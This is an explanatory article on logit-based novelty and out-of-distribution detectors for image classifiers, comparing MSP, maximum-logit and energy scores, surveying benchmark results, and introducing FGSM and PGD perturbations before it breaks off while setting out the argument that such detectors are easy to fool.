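# Can novelty detectors built on classifier logits be fooled, and how can they be made more reliable?

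## How a classifier's logits are used to detect novel inputs

A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and it can return only the labels in those examples, which researchers call closed-set recognition. A network trained to tell cars, buses and lorries apart therefore gives one of those three labels to a photograph of a garden shed, sometimes with a very high probability. The three vehicle types are the network's known classes, and the shed belongs to a novel class, meaning one absent from its training. A novelty detector is an extra step that examines each input and either accepts it, keeping the classifier's label, or flags it for a person or a fallback procedure.

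The detectors that need the least compute don't use a second model. They reuse numbers the classifier already computes, mainly its logits (the raw outputs, one per class), and flag an input as novel when those numbers are low.

Several overlapping terms describe the task. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) defines open-set recognition as requiring a single classifier to both label inputs from known classes correctly and flag inputs from unseen ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is broader and separates in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, from inputs of any other source. According to *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), OOD detection covers every kind of shift, including low-level ones, while open-set recognition concerns only new categories. A car photographed through a dirty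 lens may therefore be out-of-distribution without belonging to a new category. Novelty detection is the loosest term, covering any search for unfamiliar inputs, whether or not there are class labels to assign. Within OOD detection, researchers also distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data (a tractor, for the vehicle classifier), from far-OOD inputs such as random noise.

### From the input to the decision

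An input $x$ passes through the layers of the network, which turn it into a list of numbers $z$, its features. The final layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each known class $k$, and computes the logits

$$f_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k .$$

A logit can take any value, positive or negative. To obtain something that looks like a probability, the classifier applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total over all $K$ classes:

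$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}} .$$

Suppose a network has two features, and its weight vectors for car, bus and lorry are (2, 1), (−1.5, 1) and (−2, 1), each with bias −1. The first feature separates cars from the larger vehicles. The second adds the same amount to all three logits, so it represents what the vehicles have in common. A photograph of a car produces the features (2, 6), so its car logit is 2·2 + 1·6 − 1 = 9, and its bus and lorry logits are 2 and 1. The garden shed produces (2, 0), because something in its outline triggers the first feature but nothing triggers the second. Its logits are 3, −4 and −5.

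Softmax gives the same output for these two photographs. In both, the top logit is 7 and 8 higher than the other two, so the top probability is $1/(1+e^{-7}+e^{-8})$, or 0.9988.

The detector now computes a familiarity score $S(x)$, meant to be high for known classes and low for novel ones. It accepts the input if $S(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and flags it otherwise. Operators commonly set $\tau$ so that the detector accepts 95% of known inputs, which requires no examples of novel ones. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice of doing this on validation data kept apart from the training set. Such a detector is called post-hoc because it can be added to a finished classifier without altering the network. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues,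 2024) contrasts these logit-based methods with representation-based ones, which compute their score from the features $z$.

### Three familiarity scores

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class probability, the maximum logit score (MLS) is the largest logit, and the energy score pools all the logits:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k p_k, \qquad S_{\text{MLS}} = \max_k f_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k} .$$

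*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score. The paper defines energy with the opposite sign, so familiar inputs have low energy, and then negates it before applying the threshold. The general form of the score is $T \log \sum_k e^{f_k/T}$, where the temperature $T$ is a constant that controls how strongly the largest logit dominates. Setting $T = 1$ gives the formula above.

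To see how the scores differ, suppose a third photograph shows a small bus from the front and produces logits of 9, 8.9 and 1, with "car" and "bus" nearly equal.

| Photograph | Logits | MSP | MLS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (known) | 9, 2, 1 | 0.9988 | 9 | 9.001 |
| Garden shed (novel) | 3, −4, −5 | 0.9988 | 3 | 3.001 |
| Small bus (known) | 9, 8.9, 1 | 0.525 | 9 | 9.645 |

MSP scores the shed as high as the car and much higher than the small bus, but the shed is the novel input and should score lowest. With a threshold of 5, MLS and the energy score accept both vehicles and flag the shed as novel.

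A short piece of algebra explains the pattern. Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability gives

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{MLS}} - S_{\text{energy}} .$$

So MSP measures how far the top logit stands out from the rest. Softmax cancels only an amount common to all the logits, although Vaze and colleagues write more broadly that it cancels the magnitude of the features. Doubling the car's logits from (9, 2, 1) to (18, 4, 2) raises the top softmax output from 0.9988 to about 0.999999. Subtracting 6 from each of the car's logits gives the shed's logits and leaves the softmax output unchanged.

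The same identity limits how far the energy score can exceed MLS. The top probability is between $1/K$ and 1, so the difference is between 0 and $\log K$, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Guarrera and colleagues state the upper limit as $T \log K$, where $T$ is the temperature. The difference is close to this limit only when all the logits are nearly equal, and it is close to zero when one logit is much larger than the rest.

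Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, describe the three scores as one quantity with different signs. Each score starts with the maximum logit. MLS uses no other logits. Higher values for the remaining logits make an input seem more familiar under the energy score and less familiar under MSP. The right sign depends on how a given network's remaining logits behave on novel inputs, so it cannot be determined from the formulas alone.

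The car and the shed are invented, but Liu and colleagues show a similar real pair. Using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared a CIFAR-10 test image with an image from SVHN, a set of street-view house numbers. The top softmax probability was 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the SVHN image, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

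### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs. The five from known classes receive 12, 10, 9, 8 and 4, and the five from novel classes receive 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

The first common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random known input scores above a random novel one. The five known and five novel inputs form 25 pairs. The known inputs at 12, 10, 9 and 8 score above all five novel inputs, and the one at 4 scores above three of them, so the known input scores higher in 23 pairs and the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. An AUROC below 0.5 means that novel inputs tend to score above known ones. For example, raising every novel score by 12 would put each novel input above every known one, and the AUROC would fall to 0.

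The second measure, FPR95, is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. With only five known inputs, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 4. The detector then also accepts the novel inputs that score 7 and 5, which makes the FPR95 40%. The one known input that scores 4 causes both of these errors, but it lowers the AUROC only slightly, to 0.92.

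AUROC also doesn't measure how well a detector works at a fixed threshold. Adding 5 to all ten scores leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a detector whose threshold was already set at 4 would now accept every novel input.

Papers differ on which class they call "positive". Liu and colleagues treat known inputs as positive, so their false positive is a novel input accepted as known. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, treat novel inputs as positive, so a false positive there is a known input flagged as novel. Guarrera and colleagues use a score that is higher for OOD inputs, but their false positive is still an OOD input accepted as known. Switching conventions leaves AUROC unchanged if the sign of the scores is also flipped, but it changes FPR95. On the toy scores, FPR95 would be 20%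 instead of 40%, because a threshold that catches all five novel inputs flags one known input in five.

Enevoldsen and colleagues call a novel input accepted as known a "false familiarity" and a known input flagged as novel a "false novelty". These terms work without specifying whether novel or known inputs count as positive.

### From the softmax baseline back to raw logits

The earliest logit-based detectors used softmax probabilities. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold on the softmax probability improved open-set recognition somewhat but did not deal with "fooling images", and proposed OpenMax, which works from activation vectors. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the maximum softmax probability (MSP) the standard point of comparison. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty,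 Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate such detectors.

They found that the softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence but is useful for ranking inputs. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%, but it usually gave digits an even higher one, so the AUROC for digits against noise was 0.90. For CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, it was 0.95. The results were much weaker when the new data was similar to the old. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text separated it from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but from weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire, with an AUROC of only 0.61.

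In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) made the case for returning to raw logits when a classifier has hundreds of classes. Many of those classes look alike, and softmax spreads its probability among the similar ones. An ordinary image then receives a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) because its exact class is hard to determine. The paper proposed using the maximum logit instead, a score it called MaxLogit. On a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, MaxLogit raised the average AUROC from 0.760 to 0.858. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the two methods performed almost equally, at 0.9008 for MSP and 0.9022 for MaxLogit.

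The average of 0.858 slightly overstates the method's performance, because much of the gain on the scene network came from artificial images. The AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 on computer-generated blobs, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 on photographs of scenes from 69 other categories, the test closest to a real novel class.

Liu and colleagues reported a similarly uneven improvement for the energy score. On a CIFAR-10 network, replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 over six test sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC on images of textures fell. Vaze and colleagues introduced the maximum logit score (MLS) to open-set recognition in 2021. With the same training, MLS had an AUROC of 0.936 and MSP 0.901 when six CIFAR-10 classes were known and the other four were novel. On TinyImageNet, a harder test with 20 known classes and 180 novel ones,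 MLS scored 0.830 and MSP 0.827.

Later comparisons have not shown any one score to be best overall. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tested detectors on images of plant disease, the energy score improved on MSP without retraining. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) prefers a softmax score with an adjustable temperature to the maximum logit, because the softmax denominator includes all the other logits. (Adjusting the temperature still leaves the car and the shed tied, since it only divides the logits by a constant.) Shijo and colleagues ran all three scores on networks trained on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, and a different score came out best on each of these three networks. The figures are FPR95 in per cent, so lower is better.

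| Network | MSP | MLS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8 | 80.3 | 86.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2 | 47.9 | 48.7 |

Even the best entry in the table lets through nearly half of the novel inputs, and nobody had yet tried to deceive these detectors.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input, computed to alter the network's output. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of this change. It usually limits the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$, but Karunanayake and colleagues note that researchers also limit the sum of the absolute changes or the Euclidean length of $\delta$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 allows each value to change by up to about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image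 file.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, spends this budget in a single step:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big) .$$

Here $L$ is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast $L$ changes with each pixel. In the original attack, $L$ was the training loss, so the step pushed the classifier towards a wrong label. One network in that paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Karunanayake and colleagues explain that, against a novelty detector, the attacker uses the gradient of the detection score instead. The attacker adds the step to a novel input to raise its familiarity and cause a false familiarity, or subtracts it from a known input to lower its familiarity and cause a false novelty.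 Enevoldsen and colleagues use several quantities for $L$, including the maximum logit, the logarithm of the MSP and the sum of the exponentiated logits. This sum ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does.

The perturbation uses the sign of the gradient rather than the gradient itself because each pixel has its own separate limit, $\varepsilon$. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains this for a linear score $w \cdot x$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, so the score rises most when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the top logit changes by 0.2 on average per unit of pixel value, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 can raise it by 0.01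 × 3,072 × 0.2, or about 6.1. That would lift the garden shed's top logit from 3 to just above the car's 9. The slope of 0.2 is invented, but thousands of changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in a logit.

A real network is not linear, however, and the gradient at the starting image may mislead once the image has moved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

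$$x_{n+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{\, x_n + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_n)) \,\big\} .$$

After each step, PGD's projection clips the image by moving any pixel outside the interval from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ back to the nearer end. With a budget of 0.01 and steps of 0.004, a pixel that starts at 0.500 can move to 0.504 and then 0.508, but a third step to 0.512 is clipped to 0.510. Enevoldsen and colleagues describe this update, starting from the unaltered image, as the Basic Iterative Method. PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget and then applies the same update. FGSM computes the gradient once, while PGD computes it at every step. In this form both are white-box attacks, since computing the gradient requires the model's parameters.

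## Choosing a logit score: what a high logit does and does not show

A high logit shows that an input strongly activates features with positive weights for some known class. An unaltered photograph of an unknown object can strongly activate those features, while a photograph of a known object may not. An attacker who raises a novel input's logits exploits this same weakness.

### The Familiarity Hypothesis

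In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed that logit scores detect novel classes mainly by registering the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of feature activations plus a bias. Suppose a vehicle classifier computes its car logit from detectors for wheels, headlights and windscreens, each with a weight of 2, and a bias of −1. A photograph of a car activates the three detectors at 2, 1 and 2, so its car logit is 2·(2 + 1 + 2) − 1 = 9. A garden shed has a window, which activates the windscreen detector at 2, but it has no wheels or headlights, so its car logit is 3. The shed's planks and padlock add nothing, because training on vehicles gave the network no reason to develop detectors for them.

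Earlier work found that novel images produce shorter feature vectors than known ones. Dietterich and Guyer counted the active features in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Known images had about 10 features with activations above 1, and images from the other four classes had about 6.

They then tested whether the missing activity came from the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight categories of the PASCAL VOC photographs, including dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and cars. They heavily blurred the object in a copy of each photograph from the known categories and compared the features of the two versions. A feature that weakens when the object is blurred is a "presence" feature, and one that strengthens is an "absence" feature. If the hypothesis is right, a novel object should lower the top logit mostly through presence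 features with positive weights, and to a lesser extent through absence features with negative weights.

The novel photograph with the lowest maximum logit fits this pattern closely. Compared with an average known photograph, presence features with positive weights lowered its logit by 6.23, absence features with negative weights by 1.11, and all other object-related features together by 0.18. Although that photograph is an extreme case, presence features with positive weights also accounted for nearly all the variation in score across the 857 novel photographs. In the novel photographs with the highest scores, these features were more active than in an average known photograph. The same mechanism therefore explains why the detector catches some novel photographs and mistakes others for known ones. Such mistakes were common on this dataset, where the AUROC was only 0.671.

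Dietterich and Guyer also tested predictions of the hypothesis. They predicted that training on extra classes would help by producing more informative features. With 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as novel, adding the remaining 80 classes to the training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, although the score still used only the 10 known classes' logits. They also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures distance in feature space. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.597 for the Mahalanobis method. They also ran DICE, which removes 90% of the last layer's weights, including all the negative ones. Its AUROC was at most 0.043 below that of the maximum logit on five benchmarks, as expected if a minority of positively weighted features carries most of the signal.

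MSP was close behind the maximum logit in these tests, at 0.878 on CIFAR-10 and 0.726 against 0.757 on CIFAR-100. The training may explain why. The networks started from small weights, and the training penalised large ones, so each feature's weights summed to almost zero across the classes. The logits therefore shared almost no common amount for softmax to cancel. For example, centring the car's logits of 9, 2 and 1 on zero gives 5, −2 and −3. If a novel object activates the same features half as strongly, its logits are 2.5, −1 and −1.5. MLS then falls from 5 to 2.5, and MSP also falls, from 0.9988 to 0.954. The car and the shed tied in the earlier example because a feature raised every logit equally, and this kind of training suppresses such features.

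The hypothesis also predicts failures without an attacker. If a hedge hides the car's wheels and headlights, only the windscreen detector is active and the logit drops to 3, the same as the shed's. Dietterich and Guyer used their blurred photographs as an extreme form of occlusion. When they replaced the known photographs with blurred copies and left the novel ones unaltered, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, barely above chance. Typical occlusion should lower it less, because it hides only part of the object.

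The detector fails in the opposite way when a known and a novel object appear together. A car parked beside the shed still activates the wheel, headlight and windscreen detectors, so the logit remains 9 and the detector accepts the photograph. Dietterich and Guyer infer this failure from how the detector works, but did not test it. They suggest running an object detector first and scoring each object separately, which only helps if the object detector also finds objects of unknown kinds. They also predict, without an experiment, that existing attack algorithms will very easily make the detector accept novel images.

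### Accuracy on known classes

Vaze and colleagues make the best practical case for logit scores. They trained MSP and two versions of a more elaborate open-set method on the standard benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for novel ones. For networks of many designs trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the novel classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 or higher on both tests.

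Ordinary improvements to a classifier should therefore also improve its detector. Longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and softened labels raised the AUROC of MSP from a previously published 0.677 to 0.901 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.577 to 0.827 on TinyImageNet. Switching from MSP to MLS added far less, so on these benchmarks retraining a poorly trained classifier would help more than changing the score.

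Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. They argue that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, and so less confident about inputs they cannot label correctly. But calibration concerns inputs from the known classes. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on cars, buses and lorries and still label a shed with any level of confidence, so the argument makes the correlation plausible but does not guarantee it. The Familiarity Hypothesis explains the correlation more directly. It proposes that a classifier needs specific features to separate similar known classes, and that novel objects are less likely to activate specific features than general ones.

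"Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?" concludes only that the evidence is insufficient to reject the idea that a good closed-set classifier is enough. One vision transformer departed from the trend linking accuracy to detection, but its pre-training had included some of the supposedly novel categories. Later experiments improved detection while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. One of them began by splitting the logit into two parts.

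### Direction and length

A logit is a product of lengths and an angle. Leaving out the bias,

$$f_k = \|w_k\| \, \|z\| \, \cos\theta_k ,$$

where $\|z\|$ is the length of the feature vector and $\theta_k$ is the angle between it and the weight vector of class $k$. After training, the weight vectors have nearly equal lengths, so the maximum logit is roughly proportional to $\|z\| \max_k \cos\theta_k$. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use each factor as a score of its own. MaxCosine is the largest cosine, and it measures how closely the mix of active features matches that of some known class. MaxNorm is the length $\|z\|$, which measures how strongly the features are active overall.

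If the weight vectors have length 1 and there is no bias term, a class's logit is the feature vector's length times its cosine with that class's weight vector, so a long feature vector can make up for a low cosine. A feature vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 gives a logit of 9, and so does one of length 30 with a cosine of 0.3. The second input matches no known class well, but both inputs have the same maximum logit.

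Zhang and Xiang trained networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged the AUROC over six other image collections, including textures, house numbers and scenes. They varied the training loss and the last layer. Focal loss gives more weight to images that are hard to classify, and center loss pulls the features of each class towards their mean. During training, a cosine classifier computes its logits only from the angle between the feature vector and each class's weight vector, so the network cannot reduce its loss by lengthening the feature vectors of easy images.

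| Last layer and training loss | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard loss | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary, focal loss | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary, center loss | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Cosine, standard loss | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Cosine, focal loss | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Cosine, center loss | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With an ordinary last layer, most of the signal comes from the feature vector's direction, and its length adds little. Under focal loss, MaxNorm is below 0.5, so novel images tended to have longer feature vectors than known ones. This may be compatible with the finding that novel images produce shorter vectors, because two groups can differ on average and still overlap heavily. The novel classes also differed, since Dietterich and Guyer took theirs from the same dataset as the known ones, while Zhang and Xiang used other datasets. The bottom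 row shows that length can be the better signal if the training keeps each class compact.

Zhang and Xiang therefore add the two scores instead of multiplying them. They tune the weighting on random noise, so the method needs no real novel images. On an already trained ImageNet classifier, this raised the average AUROC from 0.866 to 0.873 and cut FPR95 from 61.2% to 54.7%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 0.810 to 0.823, but FPR95 got slightly worse, from 73.1% to 74.0%. Retraining gave a much larger gain on ImageNet: taking MaxCosine from a network trained with focal loss and MaxNorm from another trained with center loss gave an AUROC of 0.932 and an FPR95 of 29.8%, but took twice as much training. The center-loss network labelled 72.5% of known images correctly, against 72.2% for the ordinary one. That small difference can hardly explain the improvement in detection, so detection depends on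 more than accuracy on known classes.

### Why logits have no upper limit

The length of a feature vector has no natural maximum, and neither does a logit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed what this implies for ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to an affine function:

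$$f(x) = Vx + a .$$

The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\beta$, which moves it outwards along a straight ray. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves one never re-enters it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit is a straight-line function of $\beta$:

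$$f_k(\beta x) = \beta \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k ,$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The logit with the steepest slope pulls further and further ahead of the others, so the largest softmax probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, on the mild condition that no two rows of $V$ are identical.

With slopes of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7 and no constants, the top softmax probability is 0.49 at $\beta = 1$, 0.95 at $\beta = 10$ and 0.998 at $\beta = 20$. At $\beta = 20$ the top logit is 10, higher than the car's 9, although the input has only moved away from anything in the training data. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't prevent this, because a larger $\beta$ offsets the division.

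The theorem concerns softmax probabilities and does not by itself show that the maximum logit grows. If every slope were negative, all the logits would fall along the ray while MSP still approached 1, and MLS would correctly flag the input. In the networks that Dietterich and Guyer trained, however, each feature's weights sum to almost zero across the classes. The slopes are weighted sums of the same features, so they also sum to almost zero. Unless they are all nearly equal, at least one must be positive, and the maximum logit grows without limit too.

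Pixel values have limits, as Hein and colleagues point out, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. A logit must have a maximum over all possible images, but ordinary training does nothing to keep that maximum close to the values that known images reach. For raw sensor readings with no fixed range, even a maximum isn't guaranteed. The problem comes from the network's design, not from classification itself. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distance to each training example, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. They have no comparable result for deep networks and call finding one an important open problem.

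### Novel classes that resemble known ones

In practice, most novel inputs that classifiers mistake for familiar ones are close to the training data. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) use "familiarity trap" to mean the tendency of classifiers to confuse a novel class with a similar known one at high confidence. They measured it with photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers record wildlife. They trained one network on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, then grouped the novel species by how many steps up the biological family tree they first share an ancestor with a known species.

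At one step, the smallest distance, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. The AUROC generally rose with distance but fell at the seventh step, where the novel images were plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, which would make their features familiar. This explanation fits Dietterich and Guyer's mechanism, because the logits do not distinguish familiar features of a photograph's subject from familiar features of its background.

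Vaze and colleagues had also found that novel classes are harder to detect when they resemble known ones. On CUB, a bird species benchmark, their AUROC was 0.883 for novel species that shared few visual attributes with known ones and 0.793 for those that shared more. On ImageNet, choosing novel classes closer to the known ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, but increasing a random sample of novel classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. A benchmark with many novel classes can therefore be much easier than one with a few that resemble the known classes.

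The maximum logit is still a reasonable choice for similar classes. In tests by Lang and colleagues, it did better up to the sixth step than a nearest-neighbour distance and a score based on disagreement between five networks. They also tried to improve detection by penalising, during training, features that identify broad groups such as genus and family. The AUROC for the closest bird species rose from 0.680 to 0.699 with almost no change in accuracy, but detection of distant species got worse. A stronger penalty improved detection of close species further but lowered accuracy on the known ones, which is another exception to the link between higher accuracy and better detection.

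A better classifier can even seem to make the problem worse. In a May 2026 preprint, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang measured how often a detector accepts novel inputs to which the classifier gives a softmax probability of at least 0.9. On a benchmark of aircraft models, they replaced the features of an older network, ResNet-50, with those of DINOv2, a much stronger general-purpose one. With an MSP detector, the share of known aircraft that were accepted and correctly labelled rose from 10.1% to 49.5%, but the share of high-confidence novel aircraft that were accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%.

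This comparison is weaker than it looks. The system recognises only one known aircraft in ten, too few for a working classifier, and the paper compares the two detectors without setting them to reject the same number of known inputs. The measure also puts MSP at a disadvantage by construction, since an MSP threshold of 0.9 or lower accepts every input in the high-confidence group. Chen and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on DINOv2's fixed features, and their maximum logit reached an AUROC of 0.565 on the aircraft. A ResNet-50 that Vaze and colleagues trained on the same benchmark reached 0.907 on its easier novel aircraft and 0.823 on the harder ones. The results more likely show that strong general-purpose features can't replace training on the classes in question.

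As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose EGUR-A, which changes the question from whether an input seems known to whether its predicted class has enough evidence to claim it. The classifier first names a candidate class, and EGUR-A then makes four checks in feature space:

- whether the input lies as close to training examples of that class as its members usually do;
- whether it lies clearly closer to them than to examples of any other class;
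- whether most of its nearest training examples belong to the class;
- whether the class's average is clearly nearer than the next class's average.

Each check produces a strength between 0 and 1, and only the weakest counts, so a good result on one check cannot offset a failure on another. EGUR-A combines the weakest strength with a residual, the part of the feature vector that falls outside the directions in which known examples vary. It uses statistics from known data to balance the two.

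The table shows the percentage of high-confidence novel inputs that each method accepted. Chen and colleagues first adjusted every method to reject the same share of known inputs. ViM is an existing score that also uses the residual.

| Method | CUB birds | Aircraft | ImageNet, similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 26.1 | 32.6 | 84.7 |
| MLS | 33.1 | 47.2 | 44.7 |
| Energy score | 33.3 | 46.6 | 44.1 |
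| ViM | 24.6 | 9.7 | 36.0 |
| EGUR-A | 19.8 | 7.1 | 33.6 |
| Known inputs rejected | 41.1 | 69.8 | 23.8 |

EGUR-A does best in every column, but it rejects 70% of the known aircraft, which few operators would accept. Across all novel inputs, not only the high-confidence ones, MSP accepted fewer birds than EGUR-A (9.7% against 11.6%), and ViM accepted fewer aircraft and ImageNet images. EGUR-A's lead over ViM also depends on how it sets its balance. Its rule picks the value that works best on known data, then moves it one fixed step towards the residual. Without that step, EGUR-A would have accepted 11.0% of high-confidence novel aircraft, more than ViM. Chen and colleagues justify the step partly by this result, so their claim to use no novel data in choosing the balance is only partly convincing. However, the rule also chose the best available value on a separate set of cars.

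No logit-based score in the table is clearly best. MSP beats MLS and the energy score on birds and aircraft but does much worse than both on ImageNet. Someone limited to logits therefore has to choose by testing the scores on novel classes that resemble the known ones in their application.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no choice of score can fix the problem. A classifier's outputs show how uncertain it is about which known label to assign, but a detector must determine whether the input comes from the training distribution. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog has the features that separate trucks from cars. The network's training did not require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from vehicles.

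Logit scores err in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with novel ones, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. Novel images of striped textures, meanwhile, received scores indistinguishable from those of known images. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 of MSP, the maximum logit, the energy score and a related measure was over 60%.

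Changing the score cannot recover information that the features lack. To estimate how much is missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and novel images, although a real detector cannot train on the novel ones. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on novel classes similar to those in ImageNet. The best of the six practical detectors they tried did worse. A nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better, and further training could change the features, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the linear classifier's shortfall irreducible.

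The maximum logit can detect novelty well, as it did for Vaze and colleagues on CIFAR-10, even though the network was trained to separate known classes rather than to detect novel objects. If novel objects usually lack the features that separate known classes, low logits are good evidence of novelty. Li and colleagues accept that such methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but object that logits are an unreliable sign of novelty in common situations. The iNaturalist results support their objection, with AUROC falling to 0.680 for the closest bird species.

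Parts of the argument apply less to the maximum logit than to MSP. An input that is ambiguous between known labels can still have a high maximum logit and so not look novel, as with the small bus in the earlier example, which had a low MSP but a high maximum logit. One of the paper's language tests is also questionable. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They count it as a failure that the model accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI, a different dataset. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so an operator who only wants to catch new classes would want the model to accept those examples.

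The disagreement is therefore about whether learning the known classes forces a network to develop features that novel objects lack. With two or three known classes, it often doesn't. With more classes, the network has to distinguish more things, and adding 80 classes raised Dietterich and Guyer's AUROC by 0.129 using the same score. Li and colleagues also consider extensive pre-training on many classes useful for anyone who must detect novelty with a supervised classifier.

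## Judging the claim that logit scores are easy to fool

Dietterich and Guyer expected that attackers would find it "very easy" to hide a novel object from the detector by raising the logit of at least one class. They were less confident about the reverse attack, writing that it "may also be possible" to lower enough logits to make a known object look novel.

### The premises and a worked example

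The argument that hiding a novel object is easy has four premises:

1. The familiarity score follows the logits, so an attacker who moves the logits moves the score.
2. Changes too small to notice in any one pixel add up to a large change in a logit.
3. Raising a single logit is enough.
4. The attacker can find out which way to push each pixel, and has a reason to do it.

The first premise is true by definition for MLS and the energy score. It is only partly true for MSP, which doesn't change when all the logits rise by the same amount.

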